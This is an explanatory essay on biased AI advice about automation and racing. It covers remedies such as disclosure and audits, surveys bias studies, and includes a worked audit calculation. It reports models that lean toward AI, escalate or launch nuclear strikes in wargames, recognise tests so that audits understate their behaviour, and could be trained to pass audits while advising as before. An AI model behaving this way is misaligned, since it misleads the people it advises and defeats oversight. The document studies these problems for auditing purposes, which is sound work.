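# Remedies for conflicted AI advice: disclosure, duties of loyalty, separation, neutrality, second opinions and audits

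## Why AI advice on delegation and racing may be conflicted

AI systems now advise individuals, companies and governments, sometimes on questions about AI itself, such as whether to give it more work or whether to move faster in case a rival gets there first. The companies that build these systems may profit when the answer is yes. Human advisors can have similar conflicts of interest. A surgeon earns a fee for operating, and a broker may earn a commission on the fund she recommends. Law and professional custom offer several remedies, including requiring advisors to disclose their stake, requiring them to act in the client's interest, and forbidding them to sell what they recommend. It is still unclear whether these remedies would work for AI systems.

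The managers of an insurance company that employs sixty people to settle claims might ask a chatbot whether to automate the department. Suppose the chatbot's developer also sells AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and charges by the amount of work they do. The developer would earn money on every claim the agents settle if the managers automate, but only a chatbot subscription if they keep the employees.

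The insurer is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an advisor serves. The developer's sales create a *conflict of interest*, a stake that gives an advisor reason to recommend something other than what serves the principal. The managers should worry about a *lean*, a systematic tendency to recommend one kind of option more often or more strongly than the case warrants, whether or not anyone profits from it. Either can exist without the other, since plenty of salespeople give honest advice and an advisor with nothing to sell can have a blind spot. A recommendation to automate doesn't prove a lean, because automation may well be right for this insurer. Showing a lean requires either knowing how good the option was or comparing advice across cases that differ only in whether AI is involved.

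*Delegation* means handing decisions or work from people to AI systems, as the insurer would. *Racing* means building, deploying or escalating faster because rivals might do so first. The managers face both when the chatbot adds that their competitors are already automating. Governments face the same reasoning about weapons. A developer that sells to both sides of a rivalry is especially conflicted, because each customer that speeds up gives the others a reason to buy more.

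Many AI researchers hope to build *intent-aligned* AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its principal wants. Such an advisor would not push its developer's products on purpose. Its advice could still be biased, because an advisor that tries to help can be wrong about how well AI agents handle claims. It could also serve the insurer faithfully at the expense of rival firms, which is a separate problem from conflicted advice.

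### Where a lean comes from

The obvious source of conflict is the developer's revenue. A developer chooses the text its model trains on, the answers it rewards and the standing instructions it places before each conversation, and it could favour its own products at any of these stages. The bias need not be deliberate. Suppose engineers notice that a model is rude to customers and also recommends automation slightly too often. They will fix the rudeness quickly because it loses sales, but they may leave the other fault unfixed for a long time because it brings sales in. Changing suppliers does not remove the conflict. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that AI companies are all building products that automate increasingly complex work.

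Training can also bias a model's advice when nobody profits from the bias. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text. People or other models then compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that eleven models rated AI options more favourably than comparable alternatives, and it suggests, without testing, how each stage might contribute. Public writing associates AI with growth and future value, so a model learns to associate AI with promise. Developers' instructions tell the model that it is an AI assistant. Feedback rewards answers that seem helpful, ambitious or agreeable, and "adopt AI" can easily seem all three. Later models are then trained on text that earlier models wrote, which may entrench the association. But the tendency towards agreeable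 answers can also favour not using AI, because it supports whatever the principal already wants, so a manager who likes her clerks may be told that she is right to keep them.

A developer's beliefs about AI are harder to see than its financial interests. People who build these systems often expect AI to become extremely capable, which is partly why they build it. They also choose the examples and write the guidelines that teach a model how to discuss AI, so their beliefs can shape its advice even when profit isn't a motive. A ban on earning money from automation would not prevent this.

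### The November 2026 dispute

Some of those beliefs became public in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. She reported for the news site Axios that a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. The reasoning starts from cases such as self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine is safer, the argument goes, people should drive far less. Likewise, if AI proved better than people at curing disease or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control.

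Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, which is an argument for racing. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even where they make worse decisions. By contrast, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

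Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He argued that the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish. He called the first "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He described his view of the second as mixed, giving driving, drug design and software as examples. He said more autonomy would often save lives, but some deployments may have to slow or stop while people adapt to job losses, and the use of AI to build the next AI may need limits. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post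 did not address his earlier remarks.

He in turn accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) added that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares had just dipped below their price on the day of the offering. An outsider therefore has trouble telling conviction from self-interest in anything either camp said.

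The stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Altman, too, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro pointed out. The hard cases for an advisor fall between governing and finishing a task. Settling one insurance claim is a task, but deciding which claimants to believe, thousands of times a week, looks more like governing, at least to the claimants. What a chatbot recommends to the insurer may depend on where its developers drew that line in training, and they hold strong views. Nobody has shown that the opinions Mills reported changed what Claude recommends. But an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so developers do train convictions about human control into their models, and this one ought to restrain delegation.

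Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a more widespread belief. In a Harvard lecture, he urged his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry share this belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. The belief bears directly on advice because, if automation is bound to come, the insurer gains little by waiting and may gain by getting ahead of its competitors.

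Developers' beliefs can also point away from racing. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several leading executives agreed in September 2026 on the need for a coordinated slowdown, and that Amodei published the most detailed plan for one, although other tech leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Even one company's stated views can point both ways. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative and that competition drives progress. Nobody could predict from such a text which way a model trained on it would lean, so someone has to test the model.

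### Gradual disempowerment

A chatbot that is slightly too keen on handing work to AI is probably a small problem for one insurer, but many such handovers together could do serious harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence gradually, rather than through the sudden loss of control described in most accounts of AI catastrophe. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Each handover to AI weakens that need a little. The effects also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. The resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, even though each handover made sense to whoever ordered it. Something similar can happen within the insurer. If it automates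 claims and its experienced clerks leave, few people will remain who can judge whether to automate underwriting too.

The law professor Thomas A. Smith raises a related worry about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he argues that deferring to such advice is often rational. But repeated deference over a career may, he says, erode the capacities on which human control depends, especially in institutions that require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. He argues that urging people to think for themselves will not cure this dependence, because each decision was sound. He adds that a system that prepares the record can determine, before any official exercises judgment, which questions come up.

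*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Wars, recessions, regulation or public anger might interrupt that progress, and some handovers might then be reversible.

A simple model shows why the quality of advice matters to the argument. Let *b* be what automating a department is worth to a firm after all costs. An unbiased advisor recommends automation when *b* is above zero, while an advisor biased toward automation recommends it when *b* + *s* is above zero, where *s* is the size of the bias. The two disagree only when *b* lies between −*s* and zero, so a firm that follows the biased advisor loses at most *s* and may never notice. If thousands of firms made independent mistakes, some too eager and some too cautious, the mistakes would roughly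 cancel, but if they all consult the same biased model, its mistakes all favor delegation. Better advice alone would not solve the whole problem, because *b* covers only the firm's own gains and losses, and most of the loss of human influence falls on other people. Even an unbiased advisor, asked only what is good for the firm, would let that loss accumulate.

One proposed answer is to give every person an AI representative, intent-aligned to that person alone. Some proponents of the disempowerment argument think this would help only at the margin, because companies and states could pay for more computing and so have stronger representatives. A person who sues a large company today can hope to outthink it, since the company also relies on human brains. There would be less hope of this if both sides rented their intelligence and the company could rent more. A company's AIs can also share information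 and act together, while the representatives of millions of individuals pursue different goals. On this view, people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Others reply that AI representatives that share some values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, or that a government could give every citizen an equally powerful one. Both sides are largely guessing, because there is little theory or experimental evidence on what happens when AIs of unequal ability bargain.

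### How far advice moves choices

Biased advice does damage only if people act on it, and a November 2026 experiment gives some reason to doubt that they always do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who played the human advisors. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (by about 0.9 standard deviations) and its advice as more convincing. Yet they donated an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. The differences in donations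 were not statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest this may be because the AI affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. When advisors proposed a sum, the AI's proposals averaged £36.7 and the humans' £35.9. But when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. Testing a model with single questions may therefore not show how it leans when it advises people.

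The result offers limited reassurance. Both kinds of advisor recommended much the same thing, so the experiment could not show how a strongly biased advisor would affect people. A four-minute chat about £97 is also very different from a company's daily use of a tool it depends on. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. Their own finding does count against inferring influence from trust, because a large difference in trust produced no detectable difference in what people gave.

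### Where a remedy can act

A remedy can act at five points between the developer's accounts and the insurer's decision. One is the advisor's incentives. A law could forbid a developer to sell what its chatbot recommends, or make the developer liable for disloyal advice. Either would address the revenue motive but would not change the chatbot's habits from training or the developer's sincere beliefs. Another point is the training itself, through which the advisor picks up those habits and beliefs. Only the developer can change the training, so outsiders need some way to check the result.

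Rules can also govern the content of the advice, for instance by requiring the chatbot to present the case for keeping the clerks alongside the case for replacing them. Such a rule works whatever caused the bias, provided somebody can say what a balanced answer looks like. Other remedies inform the managers, who may discount the advice if they learn that the developer sells agents or that its model tends to favour agents. Finally, the managers can consult another source, perhaps a human expert with no stake in the outcome or another developer's model, though a second model is of little use if it has the same bias.

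## Testing AI advisors for a lean toward automation

Several of these remedies depend on first finding out whether a chatbot leans toward automation, and by how much. Economists have studied the same problem in human advisors with the *audit study*, in which researchers present an advisor with matched cases that differ in one feature and compare the advice.

### How an audit study works

An auditor testing the insurer's chatbot would write a case describing the claims department, then a second version with one change, perhaps replacing the AI system with another way of settling claims. The auditor would give the chatbot each version in a separate conversation. One pair of differing answers proves little, because a chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. If the advice differs in the same direction over many pairs, the changed feature is very probably responsible, because the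 auditor held everything else fixed.

Advice comes as prose, so somebody has to sort the answers into categories such as "automate", "don't automate" and "undecided". These people should work blind, without knowing which version of the case an answer belongs to. Otherwise someone who expects the chatbot to favour AI will tend to read hedged answers as favouring it.

Comparing the two versions shows the auditor that the feature influences the advice, but she needs a benchmark, an independent standard for a good answer, to judge which version drew the better advice. Finance has some benchmarks of this kind. According to standard theory, a diversified portfolio is better than a few individual shares however much risk a client will accept, so an auditor can mark some advice as bad without knowing much about the client.

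Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, used this method on human advisors. They sent trained auditors to meet financial advisors, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some clients were chasing returns by buying whatever had recently gone up, a habit that would have cost the advisor money to correct. Others held a lot of stock in one company, or index funds with very low fees, and the advisor stood to gain by changing their portfolios. The advisors generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that made them money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, which is hardest to excuse when the client arrived with a cheap, well-diversified portfolio that needed little fixing.

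In a statement to Congress, Schoar said she took up the subject because many advisors earn their living from the fees their customers generate. She added that poorly informed customers make the problem worse, because an honest advisor may lose them to one who makes exaggerated claims.

An auditor can send a chatbot thousands of prompts that are identical except for the words changed for the test. Audits of people are harder to control this way because two human auditors never behave identically. Finding a benchmark for the chatbot's answers is much harder than matching the prompts.

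### Pro-AI bias

Trabelsi and colleagues ran three experiments on the same eleven models, including mid-2026 ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked each model 100 open-ended questions about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, requesting five ranked recommendations for each. None of the questions mentioned AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually ranked first. Nearly every list about study or start-ups included AI, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

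The researchers call this result *prominence* and reserve the word *bias* for their other two experiments, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in a list of promising careers. The right rate might be three lists out of four, or higher, so a high rate shows only that models mention AI often.

The second experiment used salaries from records that American employers file with the Department of Labor when they want to hire skilled workers from abroad. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked the models to estimate each salary. The estimates were on average 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. The difference was 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8), and it ranged from 4.6 points for the least affected model to 18.9 for the most affected.

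The researchers then ran a test closer to a classic audit. They swapped only the job titles in 495 matched pairs and kept the occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions the same. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches, so the models overestimated a real premium.

It is uncertain how much the models exaggerated pay for AI jobs, because the records give the prevailing wage, an official rate for similar workers in the area, which can differ from what the employer actually pays. If employers pay well above that rate for AI skills, a model that had learned this from job advertisements would look biased in this test while being roughly right about the market. Exchanging job titles showed that the title affects the estimate, but judging that 10% is too much still depends on the same records. Trabelsi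 and colleagues also had to exchange whole titles, because few pairs differed only in the word "AI".

Their third experiment does not depend on wages. They asked the models how many degrees and other credentials American university programmes awarded in a year, and compared AI programmes with neighbouring computing ones such as cybersecurity and informatics. The models overestimated the AI programmes by 28% more than the others, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 46%. The narrow comparison makes it less likely that models overrate anything technological. But many AI programmes are new, and a third of all the yearly records showed no graduates, which makes overestimates more likely. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to about 15% and was only just statistically significant.

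All eleven models erred in the same direction in both experiments. Developers train these models on overlapping text, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent models, and the researchers do not treat it as eleven separate confirmations. The researchers also switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for a chatbot that reasons at length before answering.

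Recommending AI as a career also differs from recommending that an insurer replace its clerks with AI. A model might overestimate AI salaries and still give sound advice about whether to automate claims work. But the findings suggest one way a lean could arise, since a model that inflates figures about AI may also overestimate how accurately an AI system would work. Testing for that requires asking models about delegating work to AI.

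### Choosing between a person and a machine

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked such questions in two ways. They first asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. On average, every model rated the human experts higher, by 5 to 31 points. People also tend to trust human experts more, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

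The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Since the expert was the better forecaster in half the trials, an unbiased model would have bet on each equally often. When the task was predicting students' performance or criminal reoffending, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. When it was predicting heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and declined to choose in the rest. The difference disappeared when the researchers described both forecasters as algorithms, which suggests the labels caused it.

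A manager who had asked one of these models whether it trusted human judgment would have been wrongly reassured. But the models date from 2024 and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, so they are a poor guide to the advice current models give. Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, and much of the pattern had disappeared. The newer models' trust ratings were close to neutral and favoured the algorithm more often than before. Their bets mostly followed the track record, and the remaining preference for the algorithm was small and of borderline statistical significance. Developers have since replaced several of the newer models too.

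In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in twelve languages whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring identifies top candidates better than human-only hiring, and separately whether they agreed with the reverse. The scale ran from −2, a strong preference for human-only hiring, to +2, a strong preference for AI-assisted hiring. All ten models favoured AI assistance, with averages between 0.29 and 1.04. Much of this preference came from rejecting the claim that human-only hiring is better. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was almost neutral on whether AI assistance is better (0.07) but firmly denied that recruiters do better alone (1.00). An auditor who used only one wording would have reported either almost no preference or a large one, depending on the wording.

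Two facts make the unanimity less alarming. AI-assisted hiring still involves a recruiter, who may well do better with a tool than without one. The same ten models also agreed in preferring remote work and the four-day week, so they share opinions on matters unrelated to AI. Guey and colleagues call the result a systematic preference but do not label it unfair, because there is no standard for which answer is right. They advise firms to keep the preference in mind when a model recommends AI for hiring.

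The most recent test resembles the insurer's decision more closely. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 21 models and 800 people to act as managers and assign tasks either to an AI system or to an employee. Each task came with the difference in expected accuracy between the two and a score for how much the employee would enjoy it compared with her usual work. The researchers described the choices with the formula

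Pr(assign to the employee) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × accuracy advantage + β₂ × enjoyment),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The ratio β₁/β₂ gives the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. For people it was about 3.5, so an employee who was ten points less accurate than the AI would still have an even chance of getting the task if she enjoyed it about 35 points more than her usual work.

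The models differed widely, even those from the same developer, and their answers depended much more on the stakes than people's did. On tasks described as low-stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. On high-stakes tasks, 19 gave it less, and five, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. These results don't look like a uniform lean toward automation, because most of the models would let an employee keep a minor task she enjoyed, even if that meant some loss of accuracy.

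The experiment was not designed to detect a lean, though. A lean would show up mainly in β₀, which describes what a model does when the two workers are equally accurate and the task is neither more nor less pleasant than usual. The ratio the researchers used to compare models and people leaves out β₀. The researchers also gave the models the accuracy figures. A real manager seldom has these and may ask the chatbot for an estimate, and the optimism that Trabelsi and colleagues measured could skew the answer.

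A lean toward automation could also affect a company's decisions indirectly, through hiring. According to *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models that screen job candidates favour those who express trust in AI, even though that attitude is not evidence of merit. In the paper's simulation, boards made up of AI-trusting members approved flawed proposals more readily and favoured proposals to delegate work to AI. If the insurer used its chatbot to shortlist managers, the chatbot might therefore tilt the company toward automation without ever being asked about it. The boards were simulated, however, and real directors may argue more.

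### A worked audit

None of these studies quite measures how much more readily a chatbot recommends handing work over because an AI would do it. An auditor could measure this by writing 200 business cases about work such as payroll, claims, complaints and stock control, each in two versions. The firm is considering an AI system in one version and an outside contractor in the other, with the same price, error rate and starting date. The auditor asks the chatbot whether the firm should hand the work over or keep it in-house. Coders then read the answers with "AI system" and "contractor" both replaced by "the provider". Suppose the results are as follows.

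| | Contractor version: hand over | Contractor version: keep in-house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI version: hand over** | 83 | 41 | 124 |
| **AI version: keep in-house** | 15 | 61 | 76 |
| **Total** | 98 | 102 | 200 |

The chatbot recommends handing over in 62% of the AI versions (124 of 200) and 49% of the contractor versions (98 of 200), so the estimated lean is 13 percentage points. Only the 56 cases in which the two answers differ contribute to it. In 41 of them the chatbot recommends handing over only to the AI, and in 15 only to the contractor, which gives the same lean of (41 − 15)/200, or 13 points.

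Because the cases come in pairs, the standard error is

√(41 + 15 − (41 − 15)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly 6 to 20 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that the label matters, and much less confident about how much. With only 20 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −9 to 35 points and the audit would have been a waste of time. Asking about each case 40 times would smooth out the chatbot's randomness, but the auditor would still have only 200 cases. If she counted the answers as 8,000 independent observations for each version, her interval would be far too narrow.

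A difference in recommendation rates doesn't tell the insurer what following the advice would cost. To find that out, the auditor can also vary how accurate the provider is and fit a formula like the one Collins and colleagues used:

Pr(hand over) = σ(α + βd + λA).

Here *d* is the provider's advantage in accuracy over the firm's own staff, in percentage points, and *A* is 1 for an AI system and 0 for a contractor. Dividing λ by β gives the lean in points of accuracy. If λ is 0.5, about what a 13-point difference near the middle of the scale implies, and β is 0.1, the lean is five points, so the chatbot would recommend an AI system as readily as a contractor who gets five more claims in every hundred right. An insurer that settles 50,000 claims a year could make 2,500 more mistakes.

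A critic could fairly object that the chatbot may be biased against contractors rather than toward automation. Adding a third version, in which the firm would hire temporary staff or install conventional software, would help to separate the two explanations. The label also implies details that the auditor left out. An AI system can work at night, and a contractor can be sued for negligence, so a sensible advisor might treat them differently even at equal cost and accuracy. Specifying more of these details in the cases would leave fewer other explanations for a difference in the advice.

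### What can go wrong

Even a clean audit would not show how often a chatbot should recommend delegation. A chatbot that recommends handing over work 90% of the time in both versions of the test has no measurable lean toward AI, but its advice may still be terrible. There is no benchmark for deciding which work to delegate, as the diversified portfolio is for investment advice.

Medicine has a similar problem, because psychiatrists and psychologists often disagree about the right treatment. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the mental health advice of 41 models without an answer key. It did include some reference points, such as lobotomy and other discredited practices, which models should rate very low, and the option of no treatment. An audit of automation advice could also include a few cases where the AI failed its trial badly and a few where it had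 done the job well for years. Those cases would catch an extreme lean, but most real decisions fall between these extremes.

Wording can also change the result. In their questions about careers and investments, Trabelsi and colleagues always asked for the "top" or "best" current options, and they cite concurrent work that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Flathers and colleagues asked whether the model would recommend any medications, because asking *which* ones would have presupposed an answer. They found that models more often suggested options they had themselves rated below zero, usually with conditions attached, when asked about one type of treatment. A manager who asks which departments to automate, rather than whether to automate any, may likewise get suggestions that the model itself rates poorly. The models' advice also depended on who was asking. Many gave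 clinicians something like a colleague's consultation and patients simpler, more hedged advice, so a chatbot might also answer a chief executive and a claims clerk differently. An audit should include some conversations, because the chatbot in the donation experiment behaved quite differently in conversation than when asked directly.

Large audits produce too many answers for people to read, so auditors often give the coding to another model. That model may favour AI, and the coding can also contain ordinary errors. Flathers and colleagues had human coders check 300 responses without seeing how the model had classified each recommendation. Guey and colleagues found that their scoring had recorded about 5% of responses as neutral when they were disagreements, mostly because the answers were in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French. Correcting the mistake did not change the direction of their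 results.

Results also go out of date, as the changes that Bo and colleagues saw between 2024 and 2026 show. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues audited were dated versions that stay fixed. Developers can update some of the others without notice, under the same name. Flathers and colleagues plan a "living audit" with versioned materials that others can rerun. They also kept far more data than they could analyse, because developers withdraw old models.

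The hardest problem to fix may be that models can recognise tests. Auditing human advisors works because an advisor takes the auditor for a real client. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and test recognition undermines audits in particular. Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with tools that read its internal states, and judged that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

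A model that treats a question as a possible test might give the cautious answer and recommend keeping the clerks, so the audit would understate its lean toward automation. Payroll questions probably look less like tests than an invented chance to commit sabotage, but a case in which two providers have exactly the same price and error rate looks contrived. Auditors could reduce the risk by adapting real managers' questions, with their consent, and could check whether the estimated lean changes when the cases look more artificial.

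### What an audit can trigger

An audit can detect a lean whatever its cause, so nobody has to prove that a developer wanted to sell more agents. But it changes nothing unless somebody acts on the result. The mildest response is to publish the result, which would let customers compare chatbots and give a developer with a poor score some reason to improve. New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary, although those audits look for differences by race and sex, not a preference for AI.

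A developer can also retrain the model. This is the only response that removes the lean at its source, but the developer may be tempted to train on the audit's own cases. A model trained that way would pass the audit but might advise managers much as before, so auditors would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. Retraining can also overshoot, and a chatbot that talks firms out of useful automation would be failing its principals too. The secret cases should therefore include some in which the AI is plainly the better choice.

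Large buyers have the most direct leverage. A government department or an insurer could refuse to buy an advisor whose lean exceeds some limit, insist on a fixed version of the model and require a new audit after every update. The limit would have to apply to the whole confidence interval, because otherwise a developer could pass by commissioning an audit too small to detect a lean. Who pays for the audit and picks the auditor matters for the same reason. The buyer would also have to decide which kinds of advice to test, since a model's score on payroll and claims is weak evidence of how it would advise a government in a crisis, a situation researchers have studied with simulations.

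## Testing AI advisors for a lean toward escalation

A foreign ministry that consults a chatbot during a crisis has the same problem as the insurer, but the stakes are higher and there is less evidence to check the advice against. Nuclear crises are rare, so nobody can compare a model's recommendations with hundreds of past outcomes. Researchers instead have language models take the place of human players in wargames, which act out invented crises.

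### From wargame to audit

Researchers turn a wargame into something like an audit study by giving the model a role, such as leader of a country, and a fixed menu of actions, so that they can compare answers without interpreting prose. They score each action by how far it escalates the conflict from diplomacy towards threats and force. They run each game many times because a single alarming game may be a fluke.

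Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early version. Eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored level *x* as

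score = 2^*x* − 4.

De-escalation scores −2, the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A country that offered peace talks, postured once and launched one non-violent attack on the same day would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in a neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another. The countries kept building up their armed forces although they had the option to disarm, and a few used nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

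Later studies still have to decide how to weight the actions. Rivera and colleagues counted one nuclear strike as much as fifteen acts of posturing, so the same average score could describe a model that postures constantly or one that avoids escalation until it launches a nuclear strike. They also tried two other sets of weights and published how often each model chose each kind of action. An auditor should do both, since a ministry would want to know about rare but disastrous actions.

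### Models that never concede

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, some of them minimal. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices.

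Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also be partly responsible, because every game produced a winner and so a player gained little by accepting a modest loss. A real leader can lose a border dispute and continue to govern.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games and lost all four. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varied the end date separately and found the same pattern. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games between model-run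 states, and in every game that the players knew would last exactly ten periods. When the players could communicate, war broke out in 42.5% of games.

### How far the setting moves the result

If a deadline can make a model more warlike, other changes might make it less so. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested several such changes in a simplified version of the 14-day game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

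| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Have the model first write a plan that balances its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Have the model first write down ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Giving the model information about escalation barely lowered the score, but the score fell by more than half when the model had to reason about de-escalation before acting. Lowering the temperature probably worked because it made the model's choices less random, so severe actions, which were already unlikely, became rarer.

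Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong claim to base on one small model and ten runs of each setting. They also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals, so some may have conceded too much. If a sentence or two can reduce a model's escalation this much, a hawkish official could presumably increase it just as easily.

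The language of a conversation can affect how often a model chooses escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as strategic advisor to Alpha, a fictional nuclear-armed country, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, the rates were 40% in English and 0% in Japanese. The language in which the model reasoned mattered more than the language of the question. In another test, which used an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%.

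Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language. But Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win and that Beta could not retaliate, described the exercise as an academic game, and did not mention civilians. The high launch rates show how the models play a game that rewards launching, and are poor estimates of what they would tell a real government.

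The description of the dispute can also have a large effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played six parties to a dispute over Greenland, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight chose escalation more often when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought the rate back near its starting point. Some of the increase may be sensible, because a country under threat has more reason to resist. The Japanese result is harder to justify, because translating a question doesn't change the facts.

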